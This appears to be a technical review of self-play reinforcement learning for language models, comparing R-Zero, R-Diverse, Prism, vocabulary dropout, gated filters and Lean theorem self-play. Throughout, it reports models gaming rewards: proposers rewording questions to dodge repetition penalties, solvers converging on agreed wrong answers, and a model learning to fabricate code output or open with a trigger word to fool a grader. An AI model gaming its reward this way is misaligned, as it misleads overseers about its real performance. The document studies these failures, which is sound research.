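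R-Zero's solver also answers without seeing a proposed solution, so a persuasive explanation cannot sway the vote. But Zhou's safeguard relies on the judge and the answering model making largely independent mistakes. In R-Zero the same model does both jobs, so its ten attempts can easily contain the same error.

### Where self-grading is useful

Self-grading works best when the model's most common answer is usually right from the start. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen and colleagues used it on simple arithmetic. Their 3-billion-parameter model could already solve 79% of three-digit multiplications, and self-play raised this to 95%. Rewarding the solver only for formatting its answers correctly gave 83%, so most of the gain came from the vote. On linear equations, self-play raised accuracy from 44% to 60%, but the format reward alone reached 55%.

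These are the best results within 100 training steps, so they would not show a later decline. The proposer's reward is also easy to earn with meaningless questions. The solver answers four times, and the proposer gets the full reward unless all the answers match or all differ. A yes-or-no question answered at random would earn the full reward 87.5% of the time.

One printed example shows how a wrong label could arise. The proposer asks for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which is about 235.7, but the solver rounds the division down to 3 and answers 235. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct errors the model makes consistently. For programming questions they used unit tests instead of a vote, though the proposer wrote the tests.

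Training on a small, fixed set of questions is also fairly safe. He and colleagues found that training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more led to collapse. A model can settle on answers to a few dozen questions without changing much else, after which the reward provides no further training signal. Small sets therefore suit training on test questions just before answering them. On a competition set of 40 problems, this training improved accuracy without a collapse.

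With larger sets, training has to stop before performance declines. Shafayat and colleagues could identify the peak using labels for only 1% of the *DAPO* problems. Self-grading can also prepare a model for training on human-labelled problems. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on such problems after R-Zero, it scored 2.35 points higher than with the labelled problems alone.

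Other systems keep self-play going longer by adding information from outside the loop. Yu, Liang and colleagues gave R-Zero's proposer a few human-written examples and mixed human-written problems into the solver's training (*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, 2025). With about 11,600 human examples, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero.

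Li and colleagues instead developed R-Quest, which teaches the solver to recognise invalid questions before self-play begins, using questions labelled by a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol. During self-play, the solver examines each new question nine times. If more than half of its responses call the question invalid, R-Quest rejects it and gives the proposer a negative reward. The question about the farmer's sheep would therefore earn a negative reward, provided that the solver noticed the missing number. After ten rounds, R-Quest's score was its highest yet, 5.8 points above the untrained model's. However, R-Quest also checks questions for novelty, so this result does not isolate the effect of rejecting invalid questions.

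Self-grading may also keep working for longer when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own expressions, which requires only simple arithmetic. Its checks became less accurate around step 200 but then recovered, while its true success rate kept rising. The checker still had to be good enough, since an untuned 1.7-billion-parameter model improved with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions improved with both.

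## Repetitive questions and the attempts to keep them varied

R-Zero's questions also became more alike from round to round. Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol sort 200 training questions from each of the first five rounds by type of task. The five most common types made up 17% of the sample in round one and 69% in round five.

### Why a rewarded proposer narrows

Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in reward into a narrow curriculum. Suppose 10% of a proposer's questions are about polynomials, and these earn slightly higher rewards than the rest, so that each update multiplies their odds by 1.5. After ten updates, they make up 86% of its output. Once the proposer stops writing a type of question, that type rarely comes back, because only questions it writes can earn rewards.

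A difficulty reward alone does not prevent this repetition, because it does not depend on the proposer's earlier questions. The reward for polynomial questions should fall as the solver masters them, but the proposer can keep the solver uncertain by changing the numbers or adding a condition.

### A penalty on shared wording

To set its repetition penalty, R-Zero compares the questions in a batch using BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and puts similar questions in one group. Then

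repetition penalty = questions in the group ÷ questions in the batch

If 32 of 128 questions share most of their wording, each receives a penalty of 0.25. Huang and colleagues found that after one round, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 48.06 in mathematics with the penalty and 45.76 without it. *Learning What to Practice* still used the same penalty in September 2026.

A proposer can avoid the repetition penalty by rewording similar questions. In R-Zero's fifth round, Li, Huang and colleagues found that BLEU had split the most common type of question into 22 groups. If that type accounted for 44 questions in a batch of 200, each question would lose 0.22 if they were all in one group, but only 0.01 if they were spread evenly over 22.

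The proposer can also reuse a pattern from an earlier batch, because the penalty applies only within the current one. One problem, to count the arrangements of the letters of "MATHEMATICS" in which no two vowels are adjacent, came up in several rounds of self-play with slightly different openings. The wording hardly changed, so BLEU would probably have caught the copies if they had appeared in the same batch.

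### R-Diverse: comparing solutions and remembering old questions

That example comes from *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), which names both loopholes. In the "surface diversity illusion", questions look different but need the same reasoning. In the "local diversity illusion", each batch is varied but the same patterns return in later rounds. Some of the paper's examples closely resemble the puzzle about 5 and 7. In each, the task is to find the smallest n such that n, n+1 and n+2 are divisible by three given numbers respectively, and only those numbers change.

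To see past the wording, they compare how questions are solved. A separate language model with 7 billion parameters turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names. A second model turns the program into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar programs close together. The similarity of two questions is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This gives a measure for each illusion:

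repetition within a round = average similarity between pairs of questions

repetition across rounds = average of (similarity to the closest earlier question + average similarity to all earlier questions) ÷ 2

Under R-Zero, both measures rose from round to round while the BLEU penalty fell. GPT-4o also compared each new question with the three closest earlier ones, and the share it labelled duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Those percentages are high partly because the prompt told it to treat any two problems that use the same core method as duplicates, and to answer "duplicate" when in doubt.

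R-Diverse uses the program comparison in the batch penalty and adds a second penalty for resembling anything in a memory of earlier training questions:

reward = difficulty reward − repetition penalty − memory penalty

memory penalty = 0.5 × max(0, closest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

The difficulty reward here is at most 0.5. If a question has a similarity of 0.9 to its closest predecessor and an average similarity of 0.45 to its predecessors, the memory penalty is 0.30, so the reward is at most 0.20 even if the difficulty is ideal. Old questions make up 30% of the solver's training data so that it does not forget them as the topics shift.

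R-Diverse raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 42.6 to 52.6, with gains in all five rounds. With R-Zero, the same model peaked at 49.1 in round three and fell to 42.9 by round five. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 56.5 with R-Diverse, while with R-Zero it peaked at 54.7 and ended at 53.1. Removing the memory penalty and the old questions from R-Diverse lowered the smaller model's score to 49.6. Removing the program comparison instead lowered it to 50.5.

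The duplicate rate measured by GPT-4o fell from 59% to 53% under R-Diverse. This check is only partly independent because the three questions given to GPT-4o were selected with R-Diverse's own embedding. If the proposer learned to write duplicates that the embedding places far apart, GPT-4o would never compare them.

### Prism and OCNR: rewarding unfamiliar questions

Prism, the system that Mishra built on R-Zero, rewards the proposer for covering more of mathematics. Before training, it embeds about 12,500 competition problems from a collection called MATH and divides them into 128 clusters. It assigns each new question to the nearest cluster and keeps a running count of visits, which carries over between rounds. The reward is

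rarity = e^(−visits to the cluster ÷ average visits per cluster)

difficulty = max(0, 1 − |agreement − 0.75| ÷ 0.4), or 0 if agreement is below 0.5 or above 0.9

reward = difficulty × (1 + 5 × rarity)

Agreement is measured as in R-Zero. Because the terms are multiplied, a question earns nothing for rarity if it is too easy or too hard. Within those limits, however, rarity can matter more than difficulty:

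| Visits to the cluster | Reward at 75% agreement | Reward at 50% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 2.25 |
| Average | 2.84 | 1.06 |
| Three times the average | 1.25 | 0.47 |

An untrained model's questions fell into 89 of the 128 clusters. R-Zero's fell into 65, and one of those held 951 questions, nearly all asking when one polynomial divides another. Prism's questions fell into 107. After four rounds, Prism averaged 52.5 over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9 for R-Zero.

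The size of that lead is uncertain. Mishra describes the R-Zero scores as a new run under the same conditions, but five of the seven match the scores in *R-Diverse* to two decimal places, which is very unlikely for separate runs. The rarity weight also needed careful tuning. On MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, a weight of 5 gave 81.0%, while weights of 1 and 8 gave 78.3% and 78.8%, both below R-Zero's 79.6%.

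*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) measures novelty from the solver's side. It trains a detector on problems that the solver has already practised, using the solver's internal representations of them. The detector sees only familiar problems, so it learns what "familiar" looks like without needing examples of novelty. In outline,

reward = existing reward − penalty if the detector recognises the question as familiar

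This measures novelty against what the solver has practised, so a reworded question should still count as familiar if the solver represents it the same way as the original.

Li, Huang and colleagues ran these methods alongside their own system, R-Quest, which checks questions for validity and novelty. The table shows each method's best average mathematics score over five rounds. OctoThinker is a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama.

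| Method | Qwen3, 4 billion | OctoThinker, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.2 | 24.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| OCNR | 49.6 | 28.1 |
| R-Diverse | 49.8 | 28.6 |
| R-Quest | 51.6 | 30.7 |

R-Diverse beat R-Zero's best score by 3.5 points in its own paper but by only 0.7 in this comparison, and OCNR did no better than R-Zero on the smaller model. A team with a competing method ran the comparison, but it is the only one that trains and tests all of these systems in the same way.

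### Vocabulary dropout: blocking words at random

The methods so far change what the proposer earns. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, instead restrict what it can write. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each batch, vocabulary dropout blocks a random selection of them:

probability that a token is available = α

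With α at 0.75, each batch blocks a different quarter of the proposer's vocabulary, except for a few formatting tokens, so the proposer can't keep using one fixed template. The reward is the same as in R-Zero. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds, from three runs each.

| Version | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
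| R-Zero, full vocabulary | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| α = 0.85 | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| α = 0.75 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

If the errors on the six benchmarks are independent, the larger model's gain of 4.4 points has a standard error of about 1.7. The smaller model's best gain was 1.0 point, with a standard error of about 0.7, so it could easily be chance. Dineen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model can't find good substitutes when too many tokens are missing. Dropout also lowered the score by 1.4 points when an 8-billion-parameter proposer taught a 4-billion-parameter solver.

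Blocking words could produce variety by producing nonsense, so the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check the questions of suitable difficulty from the final round:

| Model and method | Questions of suitable difficulty | Well-posed | Correctly answered by the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, R-Zero | 946 | 850 (90%) | 275 (29%) |
| 4 billion, α = 0.75 | 1,222 | 925 (76%) | 269 (22%) |
| 8 billion, R-Zero | 510 | 465 (91%) | 163 (32%) |
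| 8 billion, α = 0.75 | 1,408 | 1,112 (79%) | 325 (23%) |

Dropout lowered the average quality of the questions. With the larger model, it still doubled the number of correct questions, because far more had a suitable difficulty. The smaller model did not benefit in this way. In a separate test, a new 4-billion-parameter model trained only on questions from the larger model whose answers a stronger model had confirmed. It scored 41.3 with the dropout questions and 38.2 with R-Zero's, so the dropout questions themselves were better training material.

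### Human examples and documents

Another way to keep questions varied is to bring in material that the proposer did not write. Yu, Mou and colleagues had several language models write 1,000 queries each and measured the variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct types in a set. On this measure, 100 copies of one question score 1 and 100 unrelated questions score 100. The two most varied models scored 12.0 and 11.1 without examples. Prompting with a whole set of human-written instructions raised the score to 29.1, above the instructions' own score of 20.0. Generating new queries from a single example raised it much less. None of these models had trained as proposers, so the test does not show whether the variety would last once they were trained with a reward.

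R-Few, the system by Yu, Liang and colleagues that adds human-written problems to R-Zero, applies this idea during training. It gives the proposer zero to five human-written examples each time the proposer writes a question, and keeps R-Zero's reward. The examples come from a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web.

SPICE, which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses documents. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in it, so the label comes from the text and not from a vote. As Yu, Liang and colleagues give it, the proposer's reward for a valid question is

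reward = e^(−(variance − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

where the variance is p(1−p) for answers that are either right or wrong. The reward is 1 at a solve rate of one half, 0.92 at 30% or 70%, and 0.28 at 10% or 90%. Like R-Zero's difficulty reward, it gives no credit for novelty. Variety comes from the choice of documents.

The table shows averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. The last row is a model trained on all of WebInstruct.

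| Method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, about 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, about 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| All 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Variety accounts for only part of these gains, because R-Few's solver also trains directly on the human problems and SPICE has more reliable labels than R-Zero.

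Both systems partly give up the aim of learning without data. R-Few still needs thousands of human questions with answers, and its proposer may stay close to their topics. Yu, Liang and colleagues found that human examples from one subject mostly improved the model in that subject. Developers can therefore use the examples to steer training, but the finding also suggests that the choice of examples limits it. SPICE needs no human-written questions but does need a large body of human text.

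Most of the other remedies also depend on something outside the two models. Prism builds its map of mathematics from human-written problems, although the solver never trains on them. R-Diverse relies on a code-writing model larger than the 4-billion-parameter solver, and R-Quest relies on labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. Vocabulary dropout is the clearest exception, because it needs only the two models and a random number generator.

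### What the diversity measures miss

Counting different word pairs is a common way to measure variety, but a proposer can raise the count by writing longer questions, even if their content is no more varied. When Yu, Liang and colleagues ran R-Zero, this score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then recovered as the questions grew much longer.

Embeddings are more reliable, but they have similar weaknesses. Dineen and colleagues found that R-Zero's questions narrowed almost entirely between the first and second rounds. Word overlap showed no change, and neither did the share of questions whose embeddings were far from those of earlier rounds. The Vendi score, which used the same embeddings, did show the narrowing. The result can therefore depend on how a measure uses the embeddings as well as on what they capture.

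Once a measure becomes part of the reward, the proposer can learn to exploit it. Under Prism, a proposer with one template for each of the 128 clusters would have perfect coverage. Under R-Diverse, it might add a pointless step to a familiar problem, which changes the program but not the skill needed to solve it. Neither team reports such behaviour, but neither tested for it with an independent measure. Mishra acknowledges that Prism rewards and measures coverage in the same embedding space.

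R-Quest avoids distances and asks a model directly whether two questions set the same task. Comparing every pair in a batch would take too long, so it compares each question with eight others and rejects it if any of them match. If a share q of the batch is of the same type,

chance of passing ≈ (1 − q)⁸

This is 43% when q is 10% and 6% when q is 30%. The judge is a frozen copy of the original model, so the proposer might still find pairs that the judge gets wrong.

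Another approach is to measure how much a model could learn from a set of questions. Epiplexity estimates the amount of learnable structure in a text by tracking how a model's predictions improve as it trains on the text. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) used it to show that rewards are a poor measure of learnable structure. On one kind of programming task, the proposer's reward rose from −0.78 to −0.48 in a single round, while epiplexity rose by about 1%. Dineen and colleagues found that vocabulary dropout raised epiplexity by about 35%.

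More variety does not always improve results, even when the measure of variety is sound. Li, Huang and colleagues raised the number of comparisons in R-Quest from 8 to 16. In round four, this lowered the share of the five most common question types from 30.0% to 16.8%, but mathematics scores were lower in every round. They suggest that the stricter rule rejected harder versions of familiar problems, which the solver still needed. Mishra attributes Prism's poor result at a weight of 8 to the proposer favouring obscure clusters over good questions.

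### How long the runs lasted

R-Zero usually peaks around the third round, so a remedy has to be tested well past that point to show that it prevents the decline. The table compares scores at the end of each experiment. Benchmarks and settings differ between rows, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Method and model size | Rounds | Before training | R-Zero at the end | Method at the end |
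|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prism, 4 billion | 4 | 40.3 | 49.9 | 52.5 |
| R-Diverse, 4 billion | 5 | 42.6 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| Vocabulary dropout, 8 billion | 5 | 38.9 | 39.4 | 43.8 |
| R-Few, 4 billion | 10 short ones | 41.9 | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| R-Quest, 4 billion | 10 | 46.2 | 34.6 | 51.9 |

Prism's test is the weakest. Five of the R-Zero scores in its table match those that *R-Diverse* reports for R-Zero's peak in round three, so the table may compare four rounds of Prism with three of R-Zero. R-Diverse ran past the point where R-Zero declined and was still improving when its run ended.

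Rounds also differ in length. The solver takes 10 training steps per round in R-Few, 15 in R-Diverse and 20 in Prism, so R-Few's ten rounds total 100 steps, R-Diverse's five total 75 and Prism's four total 80. R-Few also uses batches of 512, four times the size of R-Diverse's.

Li, Huang and colleagues show that a longer run can change how well a method appears to work. They tested one version of R-Quest with only the novelty check and another with only the validity check. After five rounds, the best scores were 50.3 and 51.0 respectively, both above R-Zero's peak of 49.1. When they continued to ten rounds, the novelty-only version collapsed late in the run, while the validity-only version declined slightly and stayed above the untrained model.

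## A controlled test of filters against rewards

R-Quest's validity check had a lasting benefit, which suggests that filtering out bad tasks may matter a great deal. But R-Quest also penalised the proposer for invalid questions, so its filter and its reward changed together. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Survive or Collapse*. They conclude that the filter determines whether self-play collapses, and that no reward they tried could replace the filter.

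### The design

One small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, plays both roles. The proposer writes a Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The researchers varied three things:

- The solver's reward. A grounded solver earns 1 for matching the output that Python computes and 0 otherwise. An intrinsic solver earns the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. If six attempts agree, each of them earns 6/16, right or wrong.
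- The proposer's reward. It is always 1 minus the solve rate over eight new attempts. A grounded proposer's solve rate counts matches with Python's output, and an intrinsic proposer's counts matches with the output that the proposer itself claimed.
- The gate. When it is on, a program enters the training pool only if it runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, every proposal that the system can parse gets in.

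Python programs can have unpredictable outputs, and the model has already learned a lot of Python, so the researchers repeated the runs in a control language they designed, with 15 operations and two whole-number variables. Each expression either always gives the same whole number or fails, for example by dividing by zero.

### Seven runs

The untrained model scored about 0.14 on the Python test and 0.53 on the control test.

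| Gate | Proposer | Solver | Python | Control language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run that used the gate learned, while every run without it fell below 1%. The same split appeared on tests of predicting a program's input and on tests of writing code.

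With the gate on, rewarding agreement instead of correctness lowered the score by only four points. This may be partly because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, describes a run with majority-vote labels. At the start, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers did not match the wrong label either and so were correctly left unrewarded.

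The result in the control language was less one-sided. Without the gate, the outcome depended on the solver's reward, with grounded solvers staying near the baseline and intrinsic ones falling well below it. The test had 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about four points, and the 0.58 of one ungated run is indistinguishable from the 0.60 of a gated one.

### Two routes to collapse

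An intrinsic solver collapses by learning to give the same answer on every attempt, even a wrong one, as the self-grading models of Shafayat and colleagues did. If six of its 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and only four give the correct one, training reinforces the wrong one. Once all 16 agree, the gradient vanishes, so training can't correct the error. Pu and colleagues found that, without the gate, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy rose to about 1, its maximum, within roughly 200 steps.

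A grounded solver can't earn reward this way, but it still needs tasks with a definite answer. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimals, or on hash randomisation, which can change the order in which Python prints a set of words between runs. A solver can't reliably predict such output, so its solve rate is low and the proposer's reward is high. The pool filled with these programs, and the solver's reward stopped being informative.

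The control language has no ambiguous outputs, which explains why grounded solvers did not collapse there. Intrinsic solvers still collapsed, so their collapse does not require ambiguity. Without the gate, the pool could still take in expressions that fail, and when a task has no answer, an answer the solver agrees on can't be correct.

### How a truthful proposer speeds the collapse

With the gate off and an intrinsic solver, the Python run collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer measured difficulty against the true output than when it relied on its own claims, although both runs ended near zero. This is the opposite of what one would expect, and Pu and colleagues call it the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the grounded proposer concentrating on clean, well-structured programs, where the solver's attempts most easily converge on one answer, which need not be correct to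 earn the solver's reward.

The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one pair of runs and the researchers report no repeats. They also argue elsewhere that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with clean tasks being the fastest path. In the control language, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 0.38, against 0.18 for the other run. With the gate on, the two proposers did equally well in Python. The safer conclusion is that accurate information about difficulty does not protect a solver that grades itself.

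### A gate that leaks

Real gates are imperfect, so Pu and colleagues let a fixed share of the failing programs through in runs with the intrinsic proposer and solver. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but dropped to 0.004 at 40%.

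At a 40% leak, the model lost almost all its ability on the task it was practising, but its score on a broader test that mixed several kinds of task rose slightly, from 0.313 to 0.329. Developers who watch only an average score could miss such a collapse.

The leak rate is the share of failing programs that get in, which is different from the share of the pool that is bad. The latter also depends on how often the proposer writes programs that pass:

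bad share of new tasks = leak × failing share ÷ (passing share + leak × failing share)

| Proposals that pass the check | Bad share at 5% leak | At 20% leak | At 40% leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 2% | 4% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 29% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 78% |

A 20% leak is therefore harmless while the proposer writes mostly sound programs, but it becomes serious if the proposer starts to write more failing ones. This is one way a self-play loop can amplify a small fault.

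To test whether a leak does harm only at the start of training, the researchers also trained for 150 steps with a strict gate and then resumed with a 5% leak. This run scored about as well as the strict one until step 400, but at step 500 it scored 0.481, while the strict run scored 0.686. This is puzzling because a 5% leak from the beginning had done almost no harm. Either late leaks are worse, or single runs vary so much that the exact thresholds mean little.

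### Why fixed tasks tolerate more noise

Studies of noisy grading on fixed sets of problems paint a more forgiving picture. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a grader's errors in one number:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. If w is the probability that the model answers wrongly, their simplest model of GRPO gives

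rate of change of w = −η × (J ÷ σ) × [w(1 − w)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so J alone decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. Noise that leaves J above zero should only slow the learning.

The test used Python programming problems, with grades flipped at random. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model solved 12.8% of the problems. The table shows averages over five runs.

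| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up.

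In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found similar tolerance in a model with 8 billion parameters. With probability q, they inverted every grade in a group of attempts. An inverted group pushes the solver in the opposite direction, so the average update keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − 2q. The model's score stayed within one point of clean training up to 20% noise and within about two points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. The test had only 90 problems, so the confidence interval at 20% noise includes a loss of nearly three points, and the researchers decline to name a general threshold.

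Pu and colleagues compare their leak with these results by treating the gate as a grader of tasks. A 40% leak then gives a J of 0.6, far above zero, yet the solver collapsed. They infer that self-play tolerates much less noise because bad tasks shift what the proposer writes next. That may be right, but Rad's J describes the grading of answers, whereas the leak affects the choice of tasks. The solver in the leak experiment was also graded by agreement at every leak rate. When most of its attempts agree on a wrong answer, this grading rewards wrong answers over right ones, as a grader with a negative J would. A leak experiment with a grounded solver would separate the two explanations, but Pu and colleagues did not run one at leak rates between a strict gate and no gate.

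The kind of error also matters. Rad and Plesner mostly used random flips, which a model can't learn to cause. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained a model on sums with decimals, using a grader that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and its accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Such a collapse could happen even when the grader accepted very few wrong answers at the start. Plesner and colleagues saw a milder decline with a 4-billion-parameter grader. The solver's true score peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.871 under a 30-billion-parameter grader, and then declined while the grader's rewards kept rising.

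Errors that repeat each time a task is revisited fall in between. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used labels that had been checked to be wrong, because earlier "noisy" data had contained correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that labels taken from the model's own mistakes lowered scores by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. In self-play, the proposer can make this worse by supplying more tasks that are graded incorrectly.

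### Does filtering matter more than reward?

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites the result of Pu and colleagues in this general form. Their experiment supports something narrower, because they tried only one shape of proposer reward. Their proposer is a minimax adversary, and the comparison left out the rewards that other designers introduced to stop such a proposer from setting impossible tasks:

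| Program | Solve rate | 1 − solve rate | Absolute Zero's reward | p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output never predictable | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prints one of two orders at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sound but hard | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

The reward that Pu and colleagues used is highest for the useless program in the first row. Absolute Zero's reward and p(1−p) are both zero for that program, so either might have slowed the collapse of the grounded solvers. A gate would still have been needed, because both rewards are positive for the coin toss in the second row. Even with a better proposer reward, an intrinsic solver's answers could agree with each other and be wrong.

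The runs also lasted at most 700 steps, so they don't show that a strict gate is enough in longer training. The self-grading models that He and colleagues studied eventually collapsed even on human-written problems, which any validity gate would admit. The most stable ones lasted about 1,000 steps before collapsing.

A gate's quality also depends on the information it uses. Pu's gate runs the program, so even the fully intrinsic system receives outside help in choosing its tasks. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) compares a test of whether code compiles with filters in which a model scores its own code. It proves that once the model gives the same verdict to everything it writes, filtering has the same effect as no filtering. A poor check can be more useful for weighting answers than for rejecting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a checking tool for which only 25% to 39% of the answers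 it approved were correct. Using it to weight the votes on an answer improved on plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, while using it as a strict filter made results worse.

The filter's position also matters. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts the strictest check after the solver. The proposer writes a formal specification of what a program must do, the solver writes the program, and a tool called Verus tries to prove that the program meets the specification. The solver trains only on proven solutions, so an impossible specification wastes computing time but adds nothing to the training data. The proposer earns no reward. It receives earlier problems labelled by difficulty and an instruction to write a new one at a given level. On one set of programming problems, the solver trained this way solved 25% at the first attempt, compared with 11% after training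 on the starting problems alone.

Filters and rewards can also be used together. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* scores proposals for relevance, and Pu and colleagues say this scoring could be combined with their filter. *CompassPlay* redesigns the proposer's reward while keeping a program or proof checker.

### Stable but no longer learning

Even the best gated run stopped improving at about step 440. It improved quickly for about the first 160 steps, while new problems came in, and then more slowly by training on old ones from the pool. Late in training with the strict gate, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. With leakier gates, that share stayed flat up to a 20% leak and rose only where training had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues blame a shortage of tasks at the right difficulty for the solver, although their formal definition of the gate includes no test of difficulty.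 They suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* reaches a similar diagnosis by measuring how much learnable structure the proposer's puzzles contain. In small experiments modelled on Absolute Zero, which has validity checks, this amount rose and fell from round to round instead of growing. Puzzles that ask for a whole program contained much more learnable structure than puzzles that ask for an input or an output. Larger solvers at first found more structure in the same data and then less, which the paper attributes to memorising.

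The paper calls good rewards necessary but insufficient, and the same may be true of gates, since a valid puzzle may teach nothing new. It recommends updating the proposer and the checker as the solver improves, giving the model more capacity over time, and having it look for outside information suited to its current level. The paper did not test such a system, and it warns that learnable structure does not always help with the task at hand.

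## Self-Guided Self-Play: conjectures that gamed a difficulty reward

Lean is a language for writing mathematics, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Self-play on Lean theorems therefore can't reward a false proof, but the theorems that the solver can prove may not be worth proving.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues ran around 200 rounds of self-play in Lean. When they rewarded the proposer for difficulty alone, it learned to write theorems that were valid and suitably hard but nearly useless.

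### STP and its filters

Two of the researchers had already built a similar system, the Self-play Theorem Prover. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, gave the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved, together with a lemma, a smaller result used in the proof. The proposer wrote a new theorem related to both, and the solver attempted it 32 times. Four rules then decided which theorems the proposer trained on:

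1. The solver must succeed at least once, but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.
2. The proof must use the lemma, which keeps the theorem on the subject.
3. The theorem must pass an "elegancy filter". The system divides the length of the shortest proof by the length of the theorem and removes the lowest fifth, because a long statement with a short proof probably only looks hard.
4. Theorems that resemble unproved statements in a human-derived collection count for more.

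The fourth rule was a response to diversity collapse. In early runs, the proposer mostly wrote conjectures about algebraic manipulation, even when it started from a theorem about number theory.

The system proved 28.5% of a collection of about 89,000 statements, compared with 13.2% for the previous best method, which trained only on the collection and so had little to learn from. In a test with another proof language, Isabelle, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved statements succeeded, whereas the solver proved at least 47% of the proposer's theorems. Part of the problem was that the collection contained flawed statements. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved ones by hand and found that 13 could not be proved, for example because an assumption was missing.

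The elegancy filter compares theorems only with one another, so if they all become convoluted over a long run, it still keeps four fifths of them.

### Theorems written for a target

Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) starts from target problems that the solver has not solved. It uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs. One copy is the proposer, one is the solver, and the third, called the Guide, scores the proposer's theorems and does not change during self-play. The target set has 3,323 problems, mostly translated into Lean by software. Bailey and colleagues used other models to remove problems that were too easy or that a faulty translation had made impossible.

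1. For each unsolved target, the proposer writes one simpler theorem that should help with it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out problems that it solves more than half the time.
4. The proposer trains on a reward with two factors:

reward = difficulty × Guide's score

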